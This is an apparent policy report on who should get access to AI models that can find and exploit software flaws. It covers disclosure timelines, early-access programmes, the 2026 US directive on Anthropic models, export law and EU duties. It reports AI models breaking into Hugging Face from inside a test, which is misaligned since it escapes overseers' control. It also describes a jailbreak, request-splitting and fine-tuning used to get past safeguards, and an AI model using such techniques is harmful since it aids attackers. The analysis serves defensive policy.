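If users install updates slowly, about 167 of the 564 flaws still open after 120 days have a patch that the average machine lacks. These flaws may be the easiest for attackers to find, because attackers can compare the program's code before and after the fix. Epoch AI's simulated attacker did this with GLM-5.3 and built working attacks on Firefox. A head start therefore makes users who install updates late less safe in one respect, because defenders' patches reveal flaws that attackers might otherwise not have found for years.

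The calculation treats every flaw alike, but maintainers usually try to fix the worst first, and an attacker may need only one flaw to break into a company. It also assumes that an attacker with a comparable model finds the same flaws, which has become more likely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent researchers and models were rediscovering the same flaws more often.

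Anthropic responded by shortening the time it keeps flaws private. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the usual 90-day limit falls to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. It keeps its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

The shorter limit puts more pressure on maintainers to act, and users learn of the flaw sooner if they don't. But Anthropic may also publish a flaw while most users have no fix. Even when a patch exists, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. At the hypothetical installation rate, half of the machines would still lack the patch after 30 days, compared with about 35% after 45 days.

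### Early access to Astra

OpenAI's head start with GPT-6 Astra followed a different order, in which defenders began preparing for the model before they had it. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, approved defenders got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an older model, Axios reported.

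By 1 September, OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI said partners in its Daybreak programme, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, would get early access to a less restricted version. All three were also Glasswing partners, so some defenders were in both companies' early-access groups.

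Partners could keep their advantage after Astra's public launch, because ordinary users would get the general model with safeguards that block most work on exploits, while partners could continue that work. Fortune (2026) described one cyber evaluation in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had made a similar split in June, when it offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. In both cases, defenders keep the advantage until attackers get a comparable model without the safeguards, which could be long after the public launch.

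The results of the two programmes are harder to compare. Fortune reported in early September that OpenAI was disclosing two vulnerabilities to maintainers, but that figure is too early and too small to compare with months of work by Glasswing's partners. Counting the patches users had installed would be a better comparison than counting the flaws either model found.

### Large companies, volunteers and the pressure to release

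Early access favours companies that are already large. Apple and Microsoft can use a restricted model to improve their own products, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike can learn to work with it before their smaller competitors do. Anthropic defends this by saying that these organisations maintain software that billions of people depend on. Fixing a flaw in Windows or in Amazon's cloud also protects the small companies that use it.

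That is a good reason to start with big suppliers, but their software isn't all that a smaller defender runs. A hospital may depend on an old program from a small supplier, or on software that its own staff wrote. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. It had about 200 partners at the time. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested patches without letting the user prompt the model directly. This could reach many more defenders than adding partners one at a time.

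Partners may also learn of flaws that threaten organisations outside the group. Quartz (2026) reported in May that US Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objected to any contract that would restrict partners from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Wider warnings would help outsiders protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable system, but would also increase the chance of a leak. Partners could avoid much of this conflict by telling trusted people how to reduce the risk without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

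Volunteer maintainers take on work they didn't choose. Sending them every suspected flaw would leave them to weed out the false alarms, but checking each one first delays reports of the real flaws. Anthropic's newer service, OSS Scanner, lets projects opt in to receive findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

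An early result shows why that condition matters. VulnCheck reported that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from OSS Scanner. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of them, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting 19. Other projects may have better results, but curl's maintainers still had to read the reports they rejected.

Anthropic tries to reduce this work by including a patch or another remedy where possible and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings. The Hacker News notes, however, that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. A maintainer who accepts a patch without reviewing it carefully may miss them.

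Outsiders have also objected that Anthropic asks for too much trust. After the May update, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the report that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash, so Anthropic can't invent or rewrite a finding afterwards. But until the report is published, nobody outside can judge whether the finding is real or serious.

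A restricted release is also difficult to sustain. The developer has paid to train the model, customers want it, and competitors may sell something similar. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had built the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It launched Fable 5 the same month. The short interval could reflect commercial pressure, quick progress on classifiers, or a decision to block most cyber work instead of separating good uses from bad ones. A developer could make its decision easier to judge by setting conditions for release in advance, such as the proportion of serious flaws that partners must have fixed.

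### Keeping the strongest models internal

A developer could also decide not to release its strongest models at all and use them only for its own work. This would go further than OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, which Axios reported would last only until the company had the right safeguards.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and gives attackers fewer accounts to steal, but it doesn't protect against the model's own actions. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for much of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. Its decision to pause some internal work on Astra in August shows that it considered internal use risky too. A developer must also protect the weights from thieves and its own employees. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had introduced restricted computing clusters for its sensitive models.

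Defenders would lose direct access to the best model, while competitors continued to develop theirs. If an open-weight model of similar ability appeared a few months later, defenders would have had no time to prepare. The developer could avoid some of this loss by scanning other people's software itself and sending the maintainers reports and patches, much as Anthropic does for open-source projects. But it would have to persuade companies to share private source code. It would also accumulate many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Maintainers would still have to review each report and get users to install the patch.

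## When governments decide who gets access

Until June 2026, American AI companies chose which defenders got a model early and when the public could use it. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials but picked its own partners. Then, within one month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

### A voluntary system with a classified test

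President Trump set up a system for reviewing new models in a 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

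A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access comes after the government's. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which company programmes often leave out, get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence to release models.

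Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot see or contest the test. They can still decline to hand over a model, and Trump set no penalty for declining.

Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Commerce's CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, the Miami Herald reported. Under the order, Commerce advises on the design of the test, but the NSA director can designate a model without consulting the department.

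### The directive on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

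Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. He gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company learned informally that a jailbreak had prompted the letter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit.

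Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Commerce has not published evidence against it. If it is right, the bypass gave access to work that Fable's filters blocked as a precaution, not to abilities unique to Mythos. Officials couldn't have known immediately whether the same technique would unlock something worse. That uncertainty would have justified an urgent investigation, but it is a weak basis for cutting off every foreign user before the investigation took place.

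On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Some US organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained access to the model, while Fable remained unavailable. Restoring the more permissive model first makes sense if the concern is unknown users, because Anthropic had already chosen the organisations that used Mythos.

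Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. By then it had trained the new classifier against the Amazon technique, a change CyberScoop expected to make defensive work with Fable even harder. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and provide computing power for official tests.

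### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices, one for cyber security and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, but did not issue a legal order. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

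On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case and thought the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had access. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach its "Critical" level. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was complying because this seemed the best route to a wider release within weeks, but that the process should not become "the long-term default".

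*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared the launch of GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, which scheduled it for 9 July. On 11 July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model began breaking into Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. Officials had reviewed the release of GPT-5.6 to customers, but their review didn't cover OpenAI's own experiments. A government that controls only releases will miss dangers that arise in a developer's internal tests.

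Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve companies' releases. That may be formally true, but OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary the review could be after that. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the review voluntary in name only. No public document shows that officials threatened OpenAI, so the pressure is an inference, though a reasonable one.

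On 3 August, the White House finalised its framework for testing AI models but did not publish the document, the test measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so any such restriction cannot be absolute.

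Surprisingly, the White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, on the same day that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American ones adopted worldwide (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The programme therefore reviews hosted models, where the provider can still change access later, but not open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. The NSA's deputy director nevertheless wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

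### What US export law can reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on dual-use goods, software and technology. It can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular product. BIS had used such letters to restrict NVIDIA's chip sales to China. For Fable and Mythos, Commerce relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries. Applying that rule to all foreigners worldwide was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

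The law treats the main forms of access differently:

| What the foreign user gets | Is it an export? | What a control can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted model | Disputed; BIS had long treated remote access as outside its controls | It can stop further use at once, if the provider can identify the users |
| Unpublished weights | Probably | It can prevent a transfer, but not recover a copy |
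| Published weights | Generally exempt | Almost nothing once people have downloaded them |

A person who uses a hosted model never obtains its weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control remote use, which suggests that they think it lacks that power now.

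Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on many of the original's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a weak basis for calling access a release of technology. Someone can similarly reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build a controlled item. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, without naming any such items.

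Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on the main question.

The law is clearer on unpublished weights, because whoever receives them gets the technology itself. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS can still send letters about particular models.

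That rule exempted published weights, as US export regulations generally do for published software. Weights count as published only if they are available to the public with no limits on redistribution. This gives developers an awkward incentive to publish, because they may need a licence to share weights with a few foreign researchers who are forbidden to redistribute them, but may not need one to release the same weights to everyone.

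In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is before publication, though a licensing requirement would probably face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. For a Chinese model, the United States can restrict the chips used in training. This works slowly and doesn't affect weights already online.

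### The precedent of intrusion software

Governments have tried to control hacking tools before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and then control their export through national laws. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". Roughly, they defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a system's protections to take data or change how a program runs.

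The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They hoped this would spare people who only possessed or studied malware. But "technology" includes technical information, and a researcher who finds a flaw often has to explain to a software maker in another country exactly how to exploit it.

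BIS proposed rules to apply the controls in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences because its security staff worked in many countries and constantly discussed flaws. Researchers also feared that they would need a licence to talk to a foreign colleague in the same office. Some other countries had already adopted the controls, and in 2015 HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with them.

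The United States dropped its proposal and returned to the negotiations. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The first covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, and the second covers sharing the information needed to deal with an attack. The American rules took effect in March 2022, with a broad licence exception for legitimate security work.

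The Wassenaar experience supports writing exemptions for defenders before a control takes effect. Commerce made a similar mistake in June 2026, when it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees and exempted them only two weeks later, for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Neither control fit how security teams work, since one team may include people of several nationalities and its software may run in every country.

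The exemptions themselves would be harder to copy. A researcher who discloses a flaw sends particular information to a particular company, so the purpose is fairly easy to check, but a user of a hosted model can ask for help with anything. An exemption for disclosure would therefore have to apply either to verified defenders or to individual requests, where it would face the same uncertainty that classifiers already do. But the provider of a hosted model can watch how a customer uses an exemption and withdraw it, whereas an exporter usually can't see how a tool is used after selling it.

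The Wassenaar process was too slow to copy for AI. Its members took four years to correct their wording and the United States took more than eight to apply the controls, while open-weight models have trailed the best hosted models by months. One advantage of the slow process was that BIS published its proposal, so researchers could explain the problem before the rules bound anyone in the United States, an opportunity Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

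The Wassenaar Arrangement is also limited because China is not a member and because members generally exempt software in the public domain. Even a perfectly written Wassenaar control on AI models would therefore have left Z.ai free to publish GLM-5.2.

### European duties for open-weight models

The European Union mainly regulates how developers manage risk and does not choose their customers. Under its AI Act, developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the usual documentation. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, meaning its most advanced abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level.

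The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including against deliberate attacks), and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. They have been in force for new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

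A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists cyber offence among four systemic risks that every signatory must examine. Signatories must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing a model, and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining the decision. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and how strong the safeguards must be depends on how the developer plans to release the model. This is hard to achieve for an open-weight model with strong cyber abilities, because fine-tuning usually undoes refusal training.

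By contrast, a signatory has to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or deletes them. It is also exempt from this commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. One company's release can therefore reduce another's obligations, as with DeepSeek's tiers.

The EU lets developers release open models without first getting a licence. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but nobody can recall copies on private machines. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it generally doesn't take on those duties.

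### Should officials decide?

Governments have a good claim to decide who gets access when the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. A developer that sells security products may also be deciding which of its own competitors get access. Voters can remove a government, and courts can review its decisions. Anthropic itself wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but that it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

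Officials may also know things that a company doesn't. Intelligence agencies can see which hospitals or power companies an attacker is preparing to target, and the government can compare unreleased models from competitors that would never share them with one another. This knowledge could help officials choose better early partners. The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's top verification tier. But there is no public evidence that secret intelligence improved the decisions in June. The only evidence outsiders can examine is the Amazon jailbreak, which seems to have been less serious than the response implied.

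The NSA is a particularly awkward judge because it protects sensitive US government systems but also breaks into foreign ones. A foreign company might reasonably worry that the agency would use its early access to find flaws for espionage instead of reporting them. The government's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities could ease that worry by publishing how many flaws agencies found and how many they reported to software makers.

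Secrecy makes such doubts hard to settle, because a developer cannot correct mistakes in an assessment it has never seen. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the unpublished framework, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd raised reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 the following month, so any such instruction did not cover every model.

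Without published rules, officials could also use their discretion to favour political allies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, gives the hypothetical example of one party's national committee getting early access while the other's is refused. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, and without published reasons nobody can rule out that the dispute influenced the decision. The government could publish the categories of models covered, the grounds for refusal and the route of appeal, while keeping secret the details of the test that would help attackers or developers who wanted to pass it unfairly.

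The directive set back foreign defenders, to whom no American official is accountable. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations but was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners. In the earlier example, where defenders start with 1,000 flaws and fix half of the remainder every 90 days, losing 18 days would leave about 456 flaws open after 120 days instead of 397. The real loss was probably smaller, since the directive did not cover Mythos Preview and partners could keep repairing flaws they already knew about. Still, a rule that leaves a foreign hospital's software unrepaired helps neither the hospital nor an American company that uses the same software.

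Competitors can make such a delay less useful. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, and advertised it as a model companies could run anywhere without worrying about borders. The release must already have been nearly ready, but the directive gave foreign customers a strong reason to try it. Cody (2026) concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

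That is true of the abilities in the Amazon report, which several older models shared. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, because GLM-5.2 performed more like a hosted model from February. A control on the most advanced abilities could still have protected people for a few months. To justify one, officials would need to show that the model could do something dangerous that attackers could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic said the officials' evidence did not show this.

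Congress could require that showing. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. The same protections would apply to restrictions on open-weight models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know in advance which abilities concern the government. The thresholds would need frequent revision as models improve, but they would give a company something specific to challenge, which Anthropic did not have when it switched off two models.

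## The control points compared on the same five users

The same control can turn away a criminal, barely slow a state and shut out a hospital. Five users show how much the results differ:

- a low-skilled criminal who pays with a stolen card
- a well-funded state hacking group
- an independent bug bounty hunter with a public record of reported flaws
- a hospital security team whose data may not leave the hospital's premises
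- a volunteer who maintains a popular open-source library and lives in a country that a trusted access programme excludes

Suppose all five users want help from a model that can write working exploits, and no open-weight model is as good yet. "Served" in the table means the user gets the help, whether or not they should. "Wrongly refused" covers defenders whom the provider turns down and those who can't meet its conditions. The columns for model behaviour and request screening describe an ordinary account on a hosted service.

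| User | Download gate | Model behaviour | Request screening | Trusted access | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | **Stopped:** he fails the check on applicants | **Delayed:** he rewords requests until the model complies | **Detected:** repeated attempts expose the account, though the card may buy another | **Stopped:** a card doesn't prove who he is, so the blocks stay | **Served:** he downloads a copy without refusals |
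| State group | **Delayed:** it must steal the weights or set up a front company | **Delayed:** it splits the work into harmless-looking tasks | **Detected:** patterns across requests expose it, perhaps after some break-ins | **Delayed:** it needs a convincing company or a stolen account | **Served:** a private copy leaves no records with a provider |
| Bounty hunter | **Wrongly refused:** she has no employer to vouch for her | **Wrongly refused:** her request for an exploit looks like an attacker's | **Wrongly refused:** the classifier can't confirm that she has permission | **Served in part:** she can check a flaw, but only organisations get help writing exploits | **Served:** she needs nobody's approval |
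| Hospital | **Served:** if approved, it runs the model on its own machines | **Wrongly refused:** it can't send its data to a hosted model | **Wrongly refused:** screening happens on the provider's servers | **Wrongly refused:** approval doesn't change where the model runs | **Served:** it runs the model locally without applying |
| Maintainer | **Wrongly refused:** the developer rejects his country | **Served:** ordinary repair work seldom triggers a refusal | **Delayed:** patches pass, but a search for new flaws may go to a weaker model | **Wrongly refused:** the programme excludes his country | **Served:** he downloads it like anyone else |

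### The cells that decide the choice

Open release gives all five users the model, so the case for it depends on how much the attackers gain compared with the three defenders. The criminal's gain is the easiest to influence, because hosted controls work best against people with little skill and no patience. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, shows how to estimate that gain. A model can let attackers make more attempts, succeed more often, or try attacks they couldn't before. If it automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, he can make 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attempts. If it automates half of his work, he can make twice as many.

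NIST warns that the real effect may be smaller, because each new target may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks attract more attackers. The estimate should cover only marginal risk, so its baseline must be what the criminal can already do.

No control in the table reliably stops the state group, which is a reason to invest in protecting the weights but a weak one for blocking ordinary users more strictly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that its members' thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers. They generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm.

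People can also get around restricted access through a vendor. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A developer that counts only its own employees and approved customers will therefore underestimate how many people could leak or misuse a model.

The state group may find it easier to get trusted access than the bounty hunter. It can register a front company, hire certified testers and buy managed laptops, while she may be able to afford none of these. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges both problems: attackers can fabricate credentials, and small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting. A long public record of finding flaws that software makers have confirmed would be better evidence in her case, because it is hard to produce quickly.

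The hunter's refusal is also one of the easiest to change, since the provider only has to change its rules. In September 2026, Anthropic told one organisation that it would no longer block bug bounty work by default, in an approval letter that the recipient put online (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). The October rules then reserved exploit writing for the tiers that only organisations can join. A provider could instead let a proven individual write exploits for a named bounty programme, with close monitoring.

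The only useful options for the hospital are the two that let it run the weights itself. Zero data retention doesn't solve its problem, because the data still leaves the building even if the provider deletes it immediately. A smaller local model is also cheaper for routine work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

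But it is generous to say that open release serves the hospital. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that a hospital needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into daily operations without disrupting them. It cites a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals, including simulated hospital networks for testing. Without such help, the hospital may download the weights and never use them.

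The hospital and the maintainer can both benefit from a hosted model without using it themselves. A supplier can use the model to repair software that the hospital runs, without moving any patient data. According to TechInformed, OpenAI plans to reach smaller infrastructure providers through security vendors, industry bodies and similar intermediaries. For the most dangerous models, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that the operator run security tests for other organisations as a service. The maintainer could receive a report and a patch this way, if the law allowed the developer to send them, but he couldn't ask the model why the patch works.

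### The decision as seven questions

A developer can work through the choice in this order:

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign that the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the developer keep the weights secret? | Outside testers' attempts to steal them; a list of every employee and supplier with access | A copy appears elsewhere, or an unapproved person uses the model |
| 2. What would the weights add to what anyone can already download? | Guardrail-free tests and hostile fine-tuning of this model and the strongest open one, with equal budgets | Within weeks of release, outsiders get far more from the model than the testers did |
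| 3. Which defenders need the weights, and can they use them? | Trials on the machines of hospitals, small firms and maintainers | Defenders report few fixes, while investigators keep finding the model in attacks |
| 4. If the model stays hosted, what should it decline for everyone? | Defenders' descriptions of their work; estimates of how many people making each request are attackers | Approved users still get refusals after the provider lifts its filters |
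| 5. How strict should screening be? | Hand-checked samples of the attacks caught and legitimate requests blocked at each setting | A stricter setting adds many false blocks and stops few attacks, or later reviews find many attacks that passed |
| 6. Who can have blocks lifted, and on what proof? | Test applications from invented companies; results for real defenders with little paperwork | Researchers with long public records fail, or approved accounts turn up in attacks |
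| 7. How long should selected defenders have the model first? | How quickly people fix flaws and install the patches; forecasts of when an equal open model will appear | Reports pile up unfixed, or a rival publishes early |

Security comes first because thieves can escape every hosted control by taking the weights. NIST recommends that a developer sufficiently reduce the risk of theft before developing a model that depends on secrecy. If the answer to question 1 is no, hosting the model protects against criminals but not against the best-funded thieves, and the developer may have to pause its work until security improves.

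For question 2, testers should retrain the rival open model as thoroughly as their own, because attackers can do the same. NIST also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which testers can cause the harm in question. If they need the weights, hosting the model instead of releasing it removes much of the risk. Neither the weights nor the hosted service is ready for release if an ordinary account is enough.

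Testers have less time with a model than attackers will have after its release, so the developer should leave a buffer between the risk it estimates before release and the risk the model may pose afterwards. NIST calls this buffer a margin of safety. It should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. Published weights can't be recalled, so the margin should also be larger before publishing them than before opening a hosted service.

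Questions 2, 5 and 7 need new answers whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. Evidence that a theft has succeeded reopens all seven.

### A developer near the open-weight frontier

Suppose a developer normally publishes its weights, and its new model scores 61 on a cyber test where the strongest open model scores 58. After hostile fine-tuning, the scores are 66 and 64. The test is accurate to within about five points, so neither difference shows that the new model is more dangerous.

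The two attackers in the table would then gain little from the release. The hunter, the hospital and the maintainer might not gain much either, since they can already download something similar. But a cheaper or smaller model could help the hospital, and if trials show that it does, the developer has a good case for publishing. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the higher score would put this model in L2 and trigger a closer review.

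The average score might not show one important difference. If the new model could reliably turn a published browser patch into a working attack and the older model couldn't, low-skilled criminals would gain a new ability. The developer should then host the model first, warn the browser makers and monitor how customers use it. NIST recommends that developers consider offering a model through an API before releasing its weights, because hosting reveals more about the model's real effects while the developer can still decide not to release them.

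To notice when small releases are gradually raising the threshold, the developer should compare its model with the best open model from a year earlier as well as the current best. If the year's total increase would have been unacceptable in a single release, the small size of the latest step is a weak justification for releasing the model.

Once the weights are out, the developer can't close the criminal's account, but it can still learn about misuse. NIST recommends monitoring forums, news reports and security advisories, and working with the sites that host models to deal with versions altered for misuse. These measures won't recall copies, but they can improve the answer to question 2 for the next model, especially if investigators find attackers using the released model for things the tests had suggested it couldn't do.

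### A developer well ahead of open models

Now suppose another developer's model scores 84, while the strongest open model is still at 58. In realistic tests, the developer's model breaks into hardened networks that no open model can enter. Publishing the model would give the criminal a large new advantage, so the developer should host it instead if the weights can be protected.

This leaves the hospital without direct access. A download gate is a poor fix because a single leak from any hospital would have nearly the same effect as open release. A better option is to offer the hospital a smaller model, after asking the same questions about it. The developer can use the stronger model to find flaws in the products that hospitals buy.

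The developer should train the model to refuse only requests that almost no defender needs to make, such as running ransomware against a live target, and leave most dual-use work to screening. If the model were trained to refuse more than that, the hunter would need a different one even after approval, as OpenAI's defenders did when GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 98% of advanced requests with its filters lifted. Screening can be fairly strict for unknown accounts if a weaker model answers the blocked requests.

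Verified users should get exemptions in steps, with less proof required for analysing malware than for writing an exploit. A person with a strong public record should be able to qualify without a company. The developer should check its screening by submitting false applications from invented testing firms. If most of them pass, more paperwork will probably hurt honest applicants more than it hurts a state.

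A head start is worthwhile because the gap is large, but it may last only 4 to 7 months if AISI's measurements still hold. At the repair rate estimated earlier from the open-source tally, most flaws would still be unfixed when it ends. The developer should therefore spend more on people who check reports and help install patches before it adds partners who will find more flaws.

### How the controls depend on one another

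Strict screening makes exemptions necessary. Because attackers are rare, most blocks affect legitimate users, and the people who do the most security work are blocked most often. Without an exemption, many of these people will switch to an open model or a rival provider.

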